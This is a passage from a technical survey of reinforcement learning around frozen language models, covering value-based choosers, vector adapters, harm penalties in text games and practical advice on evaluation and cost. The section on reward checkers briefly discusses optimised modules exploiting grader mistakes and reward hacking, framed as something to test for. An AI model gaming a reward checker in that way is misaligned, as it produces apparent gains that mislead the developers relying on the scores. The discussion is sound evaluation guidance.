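Yan and colleagues conclude that the prior cuts the data requirement by at least 90%, because ordinary CQL still couldn't deliver a salad after training on 12,000 examples. That is a fair estimate for getting a first working agent, but not for getting the best one. Ordinary CQL scored 1.33 with 24,000 examples, above CQL-Prior's best score of 1.19, and they didn't test CQL-Prior with that much data. The prior helps when data is scarce, but with plenty of data, limiting the agent to the model's proposals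 could become a handicap.

On the salad task with 1,000 examples, DQN-Prior did almost as well as CQL-Prior. Most of the gain came from restricting the choice to the model's proposals, and CQL's conservative term added little. But in ALFWorld, the conservative term raised the score from 0.49 to 0.80.

### Why more proposals can make the chooser worse

Yan and colleagues trained their Q-functions with five proposals per step, then changed k without further training. These are the success rates on ALFWorld tasks used in training, where k = 1 means that the language model acts alone:

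| Q-function | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-Prior, 2024 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.65 | not tested |
| CQL-Prior, 2024 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | not tested |
| DQN-Prior, 2025, newer language model | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first five proposals. Beyond that, a longer list is more likely to include a good action, but also more likely to include a bad one that the Q-function overrates. Because the chooser selects the action with the highest estimated value, a single large overestimate is enough to make it select a bad action.

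Here is a simple model with invented numbers. Suppose each proposal has a 30% chance of being the right action, and each also brings a 2% chance of adding a bad action with an inflated value. The chooser then gets the decision right with probability

(1 − 0.7^k) · 0.98^k

This is 0.29 with one proposal, 0.75 with five, 0.79 with ten and 0.74 with fifteen, similar to the DQN-Prior results. By fifteen proposals, the right action is almost always on the list, so adding more only adds errors.

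Yan and colleagues suggest that the overrated actions are those absent from training. If so, the conservative term in CQL-Prior should help, because it lowers the values of other proposals. With the language model used in training, CQL-Prior did lose less between ten and fifteen proposals. With proposals from a 14-billion-parameter model, however, its success rate fell from 0.92 to 0.73. The tests had too few tasks for either result to settle the question.

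A developer can check this explanation by recording the predicted values of the chosen actions. If the average predicted value rises as k increases but average returns fall, the chooser is picking actions whose values are overestimated. The developer can then train with the larger k or keep k near its training value.

### Using the values with another language model

The values also helped when Yan and colleagues replaced Qwen-1.5 7B, the model used in training, with other models. The table gives success rates with five proposals:

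| Model making the proposals | Training tasks, alone | Training tasks, with DQN-Prior | Training tasks, with CQL-Prior | New tasks, alone | New tasks, with CQL-Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 0 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B (used in training) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
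| Qwen-1.5 32B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

LLaMA-3 8B comes from a different family and almost never succeeded alone, but with the CQL-Prior values it did at least as well as the model used in training. This makes sense because the value of putting a phone on an armchair doesn't depend on which model suggested it. The 4-billion-parameter model gained much less, probably because it proposed good actions less often.

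Transfer to new tasks is less certain. A Q-function can learn that a phone belongs on the armchair in one room without learning how to search other rooms. In the 2025 experiments, Yan and colleagues used a newer 7-billion-parameter model that solved 19% of new tasks by itself. With a DQN-Prior chooser, it solved 14% to 22%, depending on k, so the chooser gave no clear benefit. On the training tasks, the same chooser raised success from 10% to as much as 70%.

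The same experiments suggest that a value function can't fully make up for weaker proposals. When Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model on the agent's own attempts, it succeeded on 59% of new tasks alone and on 81% when a value function from the same training run chose among five proposals. Better proposals and better choices both helped, but the language model was no longer frozen.

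### Values without a trained network

A chooser can store its values in a table instead of a neural network. In the 2025 system, the table records each state and action with the highest return that followed it. To value a new proposal, the software averages the returns of the most similar entries, giving closer matches more weight. With the language model frozen, this did about as well as DQN-Prior or better. Keeping the highest return suits a predictable game, but it would be a mistake for a robot, because one lucky grasp would permanently give an unreliable action a high value.

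Another option is to estimate value from trial runs. SLINVIT, the practical version of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, tries different sequences of proposed actions for a few steps in copies of the environment. It scores each sequence by adding the estimated value of the final state to a multiple of the language model's probabilities for the actions. For coding tasks, it estimates that value by having the frozen model continue from the final state and recording the reward. With one continuation per estimate, SLINVIT solved 70.6% of the database problems tested, compared with 58.7% for ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons before each action. With two continuations, it solved 73.9%.

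In ALFWorld, SLINVIT solved 97% of 134 tasks using GPT-3. It calculated values as the share of the goal's conditions that the current state meets, using Python code that the language model wrote and a person checked. If a developer can write such code and copy the environment, a learned Q-function may be unnecessary. In a real kitchen, a developer can't copy the environment and usually can't check the goal's conditions exactly.

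### Giving less credit for old progress

An agent that plays the same game many times can get stuck repeating the actions that earned points before. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit*, address this with EARN, a method that trains no network. The frozen language model proposes actions and gives a confidence for each, which the software converts into probabilities p₀(a|s). EARN then adjusts them using credits from earlier attempts:

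p(a|s) ∝ p₀(a|s) · exp(β Â(s, a))

This has the same form as the general rule, with β in the role of 1/α, but EARN uses credits instead of estimates of future reward. It keeps a reference score, based on scores that the agent has reached more than once. Actions that lead beyond this score get large credits, and actions that only reach it again get small ones.

EARN calculates credits in two ways. After every attempt, it works backwards from each gain in score and gives earlier actions less credit. It also takes the best attempt from each block of several attempts and credits the actions that led to each gain, increasing the credit in equal steps up to the action that scored. For example, if four actions led to a new high score and the lower bound on credit were 0.2, they would get 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

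The software combines the two credits and standardises the result across the proposals by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. When there are few proposals, this can exaggerate small differences. For example, if there are only two proposed actions, with combined credits of 0.50 and 0.51, standardising turns these into −1 and +1. With β = 1, the second action's odds then rise by a factor of 7.4.

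In the last four attempts, EARN also replays its best stored sequence of actions as long as each situation matches the recorded one. Sun and colleagues tested it with Gemma-4-31B on text adventures, simulated science experiments and a survival game. EARN had the best or joint-best average score over the last four attempts in 31 of 33 settings.

This measure favours replay, so the tests without replay are better evidence about choosing among proposals. In the adventure game ZTUU, with 30 attempts of 30 steps, EARN averaged 20.8 with replay and 12.0 without it, while JitRL, the most similar earlier method, averaged 6.3. In Zork III, EARN scored 4.0 with replay and 3.0 without it, and JitRL scored 2.5. Changing the probabilities therefore seems to help, but in ZTUU replay accounted for more than half of EARN's lead over JitRL. Removing the credits calculated after every attempt lowered the ZTUU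 score to 16.5 but raised the Zork III score to 5.0, so the best way to assign credit isn't clear.

### Checking a robot's movements before it makes them

The same approach works with movements as well as words. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements directly. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) freezes such a model and trains a small network, called HDH, to choose between two of its proposed movements.

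HDH collects data by letting the frozen model act alone and recording whether each attempt succeeds. It then trains a network to predict that outcome from the camera images, the proposed movement and a summary of up to three recent steps. Every movement in a successful attempt is labelled a success, even if it was clumsy, so the network needs many attempts to separate good movements from bad ones. In the simulated tests, HDH used 100 attempts per task and trained a separate network for each.

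HDH estimates the chance of success if the robot makes a proposed movement and the frozen model then continues without the chooser. DQN-Prior's target instead assumes that the chooser will also pick the best proposal at later steps. HDH's target is easier to learn because it needs only recorded outcomes, but it leaves out the benefit of using the chooser at later steps.

Hsieh and colleagues included a useful control, which was to pick one of the two movements at random. Picking at random from two independent samples gives the same distribution of movements as drawing one sample, so it should make no difference to the success rate. On four simulated tasks, the success rates were:

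| Method | Average success | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 78.8% | 0.68 seconds |
| Random choice between two | 77.5% | 0.69 seconds |
| Learned choice, without recent steps | 80.3% | 0.72 seconds |
| Learned choice, with recent steps (HDH) | 82.3% | 0.72 seconds |

The 1.3-point difference between the first two rows is therefore due to chance, and it gives some idea of how much the other scores might vary. HDH leads the frozen model by 3.5 points, but with 600 attempts per method, that is only about one and a half standard errors if the attempts are independent.

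The results on a real robot were stronger. Over 150 attempts with each method, success rose from 44.7% to 67.3%, which would be very unlikely by chance. Most of the evidence comes from placing a soft toy on a plate, where success rose from 64% to 94%, and putting a strawberry in a closet, where it rose from 32% to 56%. Success at taking a cube out of a drawer rose from 38% to 52%, which could be chance. There was no random-choice control on the real robot, so some other difference between the two setups could have affected the results.

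Hsieh and colleagues also tried using large general models to choose among the proposals in simulation. GPT-6 Astra took 7.4 seconds per decision and GPT-5 took 27.7 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that has to act about once a second. Neither beat HDH's success rate, but that comparison is rough because both had less information about recent steps than HDH, and GPT-5 had only 60 attempts.

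### Lowering the value of harmful actions

A developer can also change the values a chooser assigns to actions, to discourage those that earn points but cause harm. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested this with CALM, in which GPT-2 proposes text-game commands and a Q-network chooses among them. They labelled harmful and helpful actions in the source code of 25 adventure games and rated their severity from 1 to 3. They used these labels to measure behaviour, not to train the main version of their agent.

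Instead, RoBERTa, a language model trained on everyday moral judgements, scores each proposed command. If the score f(a) is above a threshold τ, the software subtracts 10 from the command's value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if f(a) > τ, and Q(s, a) otherwise

A penalty of 10 is large enough to rule out a flagged command whenever there is an unflagged alternative. If all the proposals are flagged, they all lose 10 and their order stays the same, so the agent still does something harmful. To prevent this, a developer could include a harmless action, such as waiting, in every candidate set.

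The table compares several versions. Harm is the total severity of harmful actions towards others in one run, and completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

| Version | Harm per run | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| CALM without changes | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty on the value, using RoBERTa | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty on the value, using the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Penalty on the reward, using RoBERTa | 2.15 | 3.68% |
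| Penalty on the reward, using the true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |

With RoBERTa, harm fell by 39% and average completion fell by only 0.04 percentage points. The paper's text gives the reduction in harm as 64%, which doesn't match these figures. Completion fell more in some games, such as *Sherlock* (from 4.40% to 2.30%), but rose from 1.79% to 3.57% in *Enchanter*.

Penalizing the value worked better than penalizing the reward. The agent learns from a reward penalty only after it has done something harmful, and a large enough later gain can outweigh the penalty. A value penalty applies before the agent has tried the action, so harm was lower throughout training. However, the value penalty relies on RoBERTa, which receives only the command and not the situation. "Open the door" seems harmless even if a tiger is behind it, and only a penalty based on what happens next can account for the tiger.

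Using the true labels reduced harm far more than using RoBERTa's judgments did, so most of the harm that remained with RoBERTa came from commands it misjudged. RoBERTa answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly, and current models would probably do much better.

Avoiding harm lowered the tested agents' scores only slightly, but it may lower stronger agents' scores more. The tested agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so they rarely reached the parts of a game where harmful actions earn points. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were harmful. To avoid harm, an agent good enough to finish the games would have to give up some of those points or earn them another way.

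## Attaching trainable layers to the model's internal vectors

The Q-function in Yan and colleagues' chooser took its description of the state from the internal vectors of a frozen BERT model. A developer who has a language model's weights can go further and replace text with vectors at both the input and the output, so the system no longer needs written descriptions of camera images or written commands for actions.

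### LLaRP: new inputs and outputs for a language model

Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, built LLaRP, which uses LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to control a simulated household robot. They detached the layer that turns tokens into vectors and the layer that turns the final vector into scores for words, leaving the stack of layers in between. The policy is

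π(a | g, o₁, …, o_t) = D( F( T(g), W·C(o₁), …, W·C(o_t) ) )

where g is the written instruction and o₁ to o_t are the camera images so far. Only two of the five parts change during training:

| Part | What it does | Trained? |
|---|---|---|
| T, LLaMA's token vectors | Turns the instruction into vectors | No |
| C, a vision encoder | Turns each image into a vector | No |
| W, a single layer | Converts the image vector to the length of a token vector | Yes |
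| F, LLaMA's stack of layers | Processes the instruction and images together | No |
| D, a small network | Turns the stack's output into a probability for each action and a value estimate | Yes |

PPO trains W and D. The value estimate takes the place of a separate critic, so the critic adds almost nothing to the cost.

The robot chooses among 70 skills, such as picking up an apple or opening the fridge, and has 32 steps to finish a task. It receives a reward of 10 for finishing and 5 for each subgoal, and loses 0.1 for an impossible action and 0.01 for every step. A planner with full knowledge of the scene works out the subgoals, which is easy in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. Possible skills never fail because the simulator moves the apple directly into the gripper, so the experiment tests the robot's decisions but not its movements.

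### Why the input layer is harder to train

The gradient for the output network D depends on h, the vector that comes out of the frozen stack, but not on how the stack produced it. A developer can therefore run the frozen model once on each input, save h, and train D on the saved vectors repeatedly. For example, *V-VLAPS* (2026) trains a value network with 2.4 million parameters on stored pairs of a robot model's vector and the return that followed. Each LLaMA-7B vector contains 4,096 numbers, so a million vectors take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

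For the input layer W, the gradient is

∂L/∂W = ∂L/∂h · ∂h/∂e · ∂e/∂W

The middle factor is the derivative of the frozen model. The model's weights don't change, but training still has to backpropagate through every layer to compute how a change in e would affect h. This requires storing each layer's intermediate results in memory or recomputing them. Saved output vectors also go out of date, since every change to W changes h.

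A prompting policy avoids all this because it samples its prompt as an action, whereas LLaRP's image vector is an intermediate result inside the policy. A developer could make the vector an action instead, as Wagenmaker and colleagues did with their robot policy's noise, but the trainer would then have to find good vectors by trial and error.

| Trainable part | Access to the frozen model | Backward pass through it | Can training reuse saved outputs? |
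|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting policy | Text API | No | Only for the same prompt and input |
| Output network | Internal vectors | No | Yes |
| Input layer | Weights | Yes | No, because the outputs change with the layer |

With a text API, the developer needs no memory for the task model. LLaMA-7B's weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. LLaRP fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, although Szot and colleagues used eight to collect experience faster. At the same precision, the weights of the 743-billion-parameter model to which Lee and colleagues attached an image adapter would take up about 1.5 terabytes.

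*eRLT* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by rarely running the backward pass through its frozen vision-language-action model. It adds one trainable vector to the model's input, reads the result at seven depths, and combines the seven readings with learned weights. The resulting summary goes to a critic and to a small actor that adjusts the robot's behaviour. In simulation, 199 of every 200 updates train only the actor and critic. The 200th also sends the critic's gradient back through the frozen model, which requires processing examples one at a time instead of 64 at a time. The software stores the original images so that it can compute new summaries when the input vector changes.

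This occasional backward pass made little difference in the one task used to test its removal. The average success rate over the whole of training was 81.8% with it and 80.3% without it. Skipping the earlier stage of training the added vector on demonstrations had a larger effect, lowering the average to 76.2%. A developer short of memory could therefore train the input on demonstrations, freeze it, and use reinforcement learning only for the output networks.

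### How well LLaRP generalises

Szot and colleagues trained LLaRP on 150,000 instructions and tested it on 1,000 new ones in unfamiliar houses, where it succeeded on 42%. The best conventional policy succeeded on 25%. It combined an LSTM (a network that carries a memory from step to step) with a language model that encoded the instruction. ChatGPT, which chose skills from a prompt without training on the task, succeeded on 22%.

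On the training instructions, LLaRP and the LSTM policy reached 99% and 98%, so they differ in how well they generalise and not in how well they learn the training tasks. The new instructions either put a familiar task in new words or required new behaviour:

| Type of instruction | LLaRP | LSTM policy | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New wording, average** | **38%** | **23%** | **21%** |
| Different verbs and word order | 92% | 85% | 58% |
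| Object described by its appearance | 26% | 6% | 24% |
| Location described by what is next to it | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Object implied by a situation | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| Irrelevant information added | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| **New behaviour, average** | **45%** | **28%** | **23%** |
| Object not used in such tasks before | 95% | 83% | 61% |
| Three objects to move instead of two | 47% | 19% | 24% |
| All objects of one kind | 0% | 0% | 2% |
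| Different action depending on whether the fridge is open | 39% | 10% | 5% |

LLaRP's scores varied widely by type of instruction. It reliably handled rephrased instructions and unfamiliar objects, but it never learned what "all" requires, and it often moved the wrong object when the instruction contained irrelevant details. When objects were described by their appearance, it did only slightly better than ChatGPT, which received no images and relied on short text messages about its location and failed actions. The ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5, so its 22% score is weak evidence of how a current model that accepts images would do.

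A 2-billion-parameter network with the same design but no pretraining succeeded on 17%, so the knowledge in LLaMA's weights was important to the improvement. When frozen LLaMA was used only to summarise the instruction for an LSTM, the success rate was 2%. Szot and colleagues suggest that LLaMA summarises poorly because it wasn't trained as an encoder. LLaRP also seems to benefit from passing the images through LLaMA's layers together with the instruction.

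A stricter version of the test ended the attempt after any impossible action and required the robot to declare when it had finished. LLaRP's success rate fell to 28% and the LSTM policy's to 12%, with one training run each. Replacing LLaMA-7B with the 13-billion-parameter version raised the score on the normal test from 42% to 46%, also in a single run.

### Learning speed and Atari

LLaRP learned the training tasks in under 100 million steps, while the network without pretraining needed about 500 million. When Szot and colleagues continued training on additional instructions with three objects, LLaRP approached perfect performance after 500,000 steps and the LSTM policy after 1.5 million.

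These figures are numbers of simulator steps, and each of LLaRP's steps requires a pass through a large model. Training ran at 700 to 800 steps per second on eight GPUs, and the model's computation took most of the time. At that speed, 100 million steps take about 37 hours.

Szot and colleagues used Atari games to test whether a model trained on text would help with tasks that involve no language. They trained a separate policy for each of 55 games, for 100 million steps per game. LLaRP beat the network without pretraining on 43 games, and its average score was three to four times as high. The frozen layers are therefore useful beyond language, perhaps because they have a general ability to process sequences. But the comparison doesn't include a standard Atari agent, so it doesn't show that a language model is a good choice for Atari. The vision encoder also had to be trainable, because LLaRP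 couldn't reliably learn even Pong with the frozen encoder from the household tasks.

### Does freezing still beat light fine-tuning?

Szot and colleagues also tried training all of LLaMA's weights, and the resulting model succeeded on only 1% of new tasks. This is not a fair test of fine-tuning, because training was so slow that they stopped after 15 million steps.

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is an alternative that takes less compute. It leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a width of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *GuirlVG* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning to find items on a screen reached 87.4% accuracy with LoRA and 87.5% with full fine-tuning. Each iteration took 28 seconds with LoRA and 749 with full fine-tuning.

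LoRA also needs a backward pass through the model. Training an input layer already requires most of that computation, so freezing the model's weights saves relatively little. Freezing them saves a lot of computation only if the developer trains only output networks that can use saved vectors.

*π_RL* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of freezing and LoRA. It used reinforcement learning to train the part of a robot model that produces movements, while the vision-language part was either frozen or adapted with LoRA. The learning curves were similar, so neither method was clearly better, but freezing was simpler because LoRA needed one-fifth the learning rate and half as many updates to stay stable.

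Other results favour some adaptation before reinforcement learning starts. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a Q-function to judge actions on an Android phone. Its input was a vector from a frozen vision-language model, and the trainable network had about 1% as many parameters as that model. They used the Q-function to pick the best of 16 proposed actions and trained a separate policy to imitate the choice. On shopping tasks, the starting policy succeeded 25.0% of the time. Training with vectors from the original, unadapted model raised this only to 31.9%, because those vectors contained too little information about the effects of an action, such as how clicking one position differs from clicking another.

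Bai and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned the vision-language model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen, and froze it again. This added the missing information to the model's vectors, and success rose to 58.0%.

Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, follow a similar order with real robots. They fine-tune a vision-language-action model on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, train a small network to compress its internal vectors into one, and freeze both. A small actor then adjusts the movements that the frozen model proposes, and a critic estimates their value. Success at driving in a screw rose from 20% to 65%. In an Ethernet cable task, replacing the compressed vector with one from a standard image encoder halved successful insertions per minute.

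However, a large model's vectors are not always better than those of a separate image encoder. Huang and colleagues compared the two in seven simulated tasks. The average success rate over training was 50.6% with a fixed compression like Xu and colleagues', 58.5% with a separate encoder, and 62.6% with Huang and colleagues' own learned summary. How the developer extracts the vector can matter as much as which model it comes from.

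A frozen model can also fail because of a software detail. According to *VLA-Adapter* (2025), a robot model called OpenVLA-OFT doesn't work with its language model frozen, because the extra inputs meant to collect information for the robot stay at zero throughout training. Making these inputs trainable solves the problem.

If the language model's weights are trainable, a new output network can damage them. The new network starts with random weights, so its early gradients are a poor basis for updating the pretrained layers. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) recommends blocking these gradients and training the language model to predict actions as tokens at the same time. Without the token-prediction training, the language model could not learn which information the robot needs.

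These results don't support freezing an off-the-shelf model as a general rule. A better default for a developer with the weights is to adapt the model first, using demonstrations or a related prediction task, and then freeze it during reinforcement learning. The vectors are then already suited to the task, and training takes less compute and is more stable because the model is frozen.

### Keeping words on the output side

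LLaRP's output network has to learn from scratch what each of the 70 skills means, even though LLaMA already has words for them. In *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) kept the image vectors as input but restored the original output layer, so the model chose a skill by writing a phrase such as "pick apple". They fine-tuned the model with LoRA and allowed only words that could form a valid command. Without this restriction, the model didn't learn.

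This version succeeded on 51% of the new household tasks, compared with 42% for an output network, and needed 20 million steps instead of up to 70 million. The output network's results match LLaRP's earlier ones in every category, so the difference probably also reflects a different base model and the use of LoRA. In a more controlled test, replacing the skill names with meaningless strings of digits and changing nothing else lowered success to 27%. This is good evidence that the model uses what it has learned about the words.

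### What a vector interface loses

A person can read a prompt or a scene report, but not a list of 4,096 numbers. Suppose the household robot wipes up broken glass with a sponge. A developer can check whether a written report mentioned the glass, but would have to train a classifier to check whether an image vector encoded it. The frozen planner in Dasgupta and colleagues' system also pushed the reporter towards the ordinary meanings of words, whereas an input layer can learn any vector that raises the reward, including one that corresponds to no word.

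Vectors can carry details that are hard to put into words. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with a USB plug, the critic had to detect small errors in position and angle. The final success rate was 90% with a learned summary and 50% with a fixed compression, although each figure comes from only ten attempts.

Vector modules are also tied to one model, whereas Asawa and colleagues' written advice can be given to other models. LLaRP's layers for LLaMA-7B don't fit the 13-billion-parameter version, whose vectors are a different size (5,120 numbers). The method in *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) can be used with several robot models, but the size of its summary vector depends on the model. Matching sizes wouldn't be enough to make a module transferable, because two models trained separately can use the same position in a vector for unrelated things.

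This matters more when retraining takes longer. LLaRP would need another day or more on eight GPUs, while Huang and colleagues' runs on a real robot took 20 to 25 minutes each, not counting the initial training on demonstrations. A developer who has the weights can keep using the same model for years, so retraining may rarely be necessary.

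## Running the training, testing it and diagnosing failure

The procedure is much the same wherever the trainable module sits. The first steps are to build the program that calculates the reward, estimate how many calls the run will make to the frozen model, and measure how well some simpler alternatives perform. The next step is a small trial run with detailed logs, before paying for the full run.

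### Build the reward checker first

Training will exploit any mistake in the reward checker, so the checker needs its own tests. A developer can run it on a few handwritten answers: a correct one, a wrong one, a correct one in an odd format, an empty one, and a long one that mentions several possible answers.

A module can raise the score just by getting the model to use the right format, which is useful but isn't better reasoning. Singhal and colleagues, who trained RLPE to write reusable prompts, used a grader for BIG-Bench Extra Hard that looks for a final line of the form "The answer is X." If that line is missing, the grader uses the first line of the reply, which usually doesn't contain the answer. Their PlanBench grader treats any line that names a single action as a step in the plan, even if the line was only part of the model's reasoning. Regrading the same replies with a more lenient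 checker separates gains in format from gains in reasoning.

If a language model does the grading, people should check a sample of its verdicts. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, had two people label 120 examples each. Their language-model judges agreed with 88% of the labels, close to the 93% agreement between the two people.

The final test should also use a different judge from the one used in training, in case the module has learned to produce whatever that particular judge scores highly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues for evidence of quality that is independent of the optimised score, whether the optimisation changes weights, selects among outputs or rewrites prompts. This check is therefore as necessary for a module that chooses among the model's outputs as for one that writes its prompts.

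### Estimate the number of calls

For a module that writes prompts or advice, the number of calls to the task model is

examples × epochs × rollouts per example × calls per rollout

where an epoch is one pass through the training examples. The 32,000 calls that Asawa and colleagues estimate for an advisor come from 200 × 20 × 8, with one answer per rollout. Small changes to the design can multiply this number:

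| Design | Calls to the task model |
|---|---|
| One piece of advice, one answer | 32,000 |
| Advice on a first attempt, with the 200 first attempts stored and reused | 32,200 |
| Reward averaged over four answers to the same advice | 128,000 |
| An agent that takes 15 steps per rollout | 480,000 |

A chooser needs k proposals at every step, so 1,000 attempts of 20 steps with five proposals per step require 100,000 proposals. Storing the proposals with each step avoids sampling them again when the trainer updates the Q-function.

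The price per call varies even more than the number of calls. In the first version of their paper, Asawa and colleagues put the cost of about 64,000 calls to GPT-4o mini at around $10. At ten cents per call, the same run would cost about $6,400.

A model on the developer's own computer costs nothing per call, but it can be slow. In *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (Paul, 2026), a local 7-billion-parameter model completed about 2.7 attempts per minute, however many the software started in parallel. At that rate, 32,000 attempts would take more than eight days. Every run stayed within Paul's spending limit of $5 per run, but the whole study cost $7.62 because nothing limited the total. With an expensive model, the lack of a total limit could lead to serious overspending.

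The budget should include testing. Distinguishing a 65% success rate from a 75% success rate by two standard errors takes about 170 independent test examples per system.

### The comparisons that a result needs

A rise in reward during training doesn't show that the module was worth adding. Five comparisons rule out most of the other explanations:

- **The frozen model alone.** This gives the gain from the whole system, which is what a user cares about.
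- **The same system with an untrained module.** This isolates the effect of training, but it can't replace the first comparison, because an untrained module may do harm, as the tax advisor did.
- **An optimised static prompt.** If this does equally well, there is no need to run a second model on every input. The search should get as many reward evaluations as the module's training, which is how Asawa and colleagues compared their advisors with GEPA.
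- **Random choice among the candidates.** A chooser that can't beat this has learned nothing useful. Hsieh and colleagues included it in their tests of a robot that chose between two movements.
- **Direct reinforcement learning.** If the developer has the model's weights, or can train a small policy to act by itself, this shows how much performance the frozen model costs or adds.

In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, reinforcement learning on the task model's weights needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls as GEPA's prompt search. But in two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached.

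The developer should train each system several times and test them all on the same inputs with the same sampling settings. The developer should also record the cost per input, since a two-point gain may not justify doubling the cost.

### Asking a language model to write the policy

A further alternative trains no module at all. PromptPO, from Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, has Gemini 3 Pro write the policy as a Python program:

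1. The language model reads code that describes the states, the actions and the reward function, but not how actions change the state. It writes a function that summarises an attempt.
2. It writes ten policies, and the software tries each one in the environment.
3. The software returns the results of the best policy, and the language model writes a short comment comparing it with earlier ones.
4. The language model uses the best programs and comments so far to write new policies.

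The finished program runs without the language model, so each decision costs almost nothing. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compared it with the best of several standard algorithms in each of 19 environments, using three runs of each:

| Environments | PromptPO compared with the best standard algorithm |
|---|---|
| Five random grid worlds | Equal return from less experience, but neither method solved two of them |
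| One maze | Equal return from less experience |
| Four robot-arm tasks (Meta-World) | Less experience in all four, and a higher return in one |
| Insulin dosing, pandemic rules and motorway traffic, all simulated | Higher return in two, and over 60 times less experience in the pandemic task |
| Six tasks with simulated bodies and joints (MuJoCo) | Lower return in four, equal in two |

PromptPO matched or beat the best standard algorithm in 15 of the 19 environments, although both failed in two of those. All four losses were in MuJoCo, where the policy has to set the torque at each joint. In Meta-World it only has to specify where the gripper should move, which is much easier to express as a simple rule.

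Much of PromptPO's advantage comes from knowledge that the standard algorithms lack. In the grid worlds, Gemini wrote programs that ran textbook planning methods. In a public version of the maze, it reproduced the layout from memory without internet access, so the researchers switched to a new layout. Gemini could also read the reward function's code, whereas the standard algorithms received only the resulting numbers. The results don't show that PromptPO is a better learning method, but a developer who wants a working policy can still use this knowledge.

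PromptPO is worth trying before training a chooser if a simulator supplies the state as labelled numbers. It is much less suitable for a robot that has only camera images.

### A study of learned agent settings

Paul tested whether reinforcement learning could choose the settings around a frozen model. There were six settings with three options each:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Prompt style | Direct, structured, reflective |
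| Tools | Never, when needed, always |
| Memory of earlier attempts | None, similar successes, successes and failures |
| Planning | None, brief plan, plan and revise |
| Checking | None, final check, check at each step |
| Step limit | 2, 4, 6 |

This makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations. For each task, a controller picked one combination and received a reward. The reward combined success, a score from the task's checker, and compliance with rules, minus penalties for unsupported claims, token use, and delay.

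One controller was a *contextual bandit*, which estimates the reward of each action from features of the task and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The other used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Paul compared both with random choice and with a static prompt. The static prompt used one fixed combination of settings plus worked examples that an optimiser had selected using the task's checker.

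The tasks were 40 jobs in a mock customer database that required tools, 40 programming problems and 40 questions that required information from several documents. These are the success rates:

| Task | Model | Random | Static prompt | Bandit | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Tool use | Claude Haiku | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tool use | Claude Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
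| Programming | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Programming | Claude Haiku | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Programming | Claude Sonnet | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Questions | Claude Haiku | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Questions | Claude Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The static prompt beat both learned controllers in seven of the nine rows. On tool use with Haiku, it also used fewer tokens per attempt (285) than the bandit (616) or REINFORCE (680).

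According to Paul's summary, the static prompt matched or beat the learned controllers with every model and every kind of task, but REINFORCE scored higher on tool use with Qwen (0.68 against 0.56) and on programming with Haiku (0.95 against 0.88). Neither result is strong evidence for learning. The Qwen results come from one run of 25 attempts per method, so REINFORCE's lead is 17 successes against 14. The Haiku results come from three runs of 60 attempts, but random choice reached 0.94 on the same problems, so REINFORCE probably led because the static prompt was weak.

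The comparison with random choice is the most informative one because it shows that the controllers had learned almost nothing. Averaged over the nine rows, the bandit and REINFORCE both scored 0.56, the same as random choice, while the static prompt scored 0.69.

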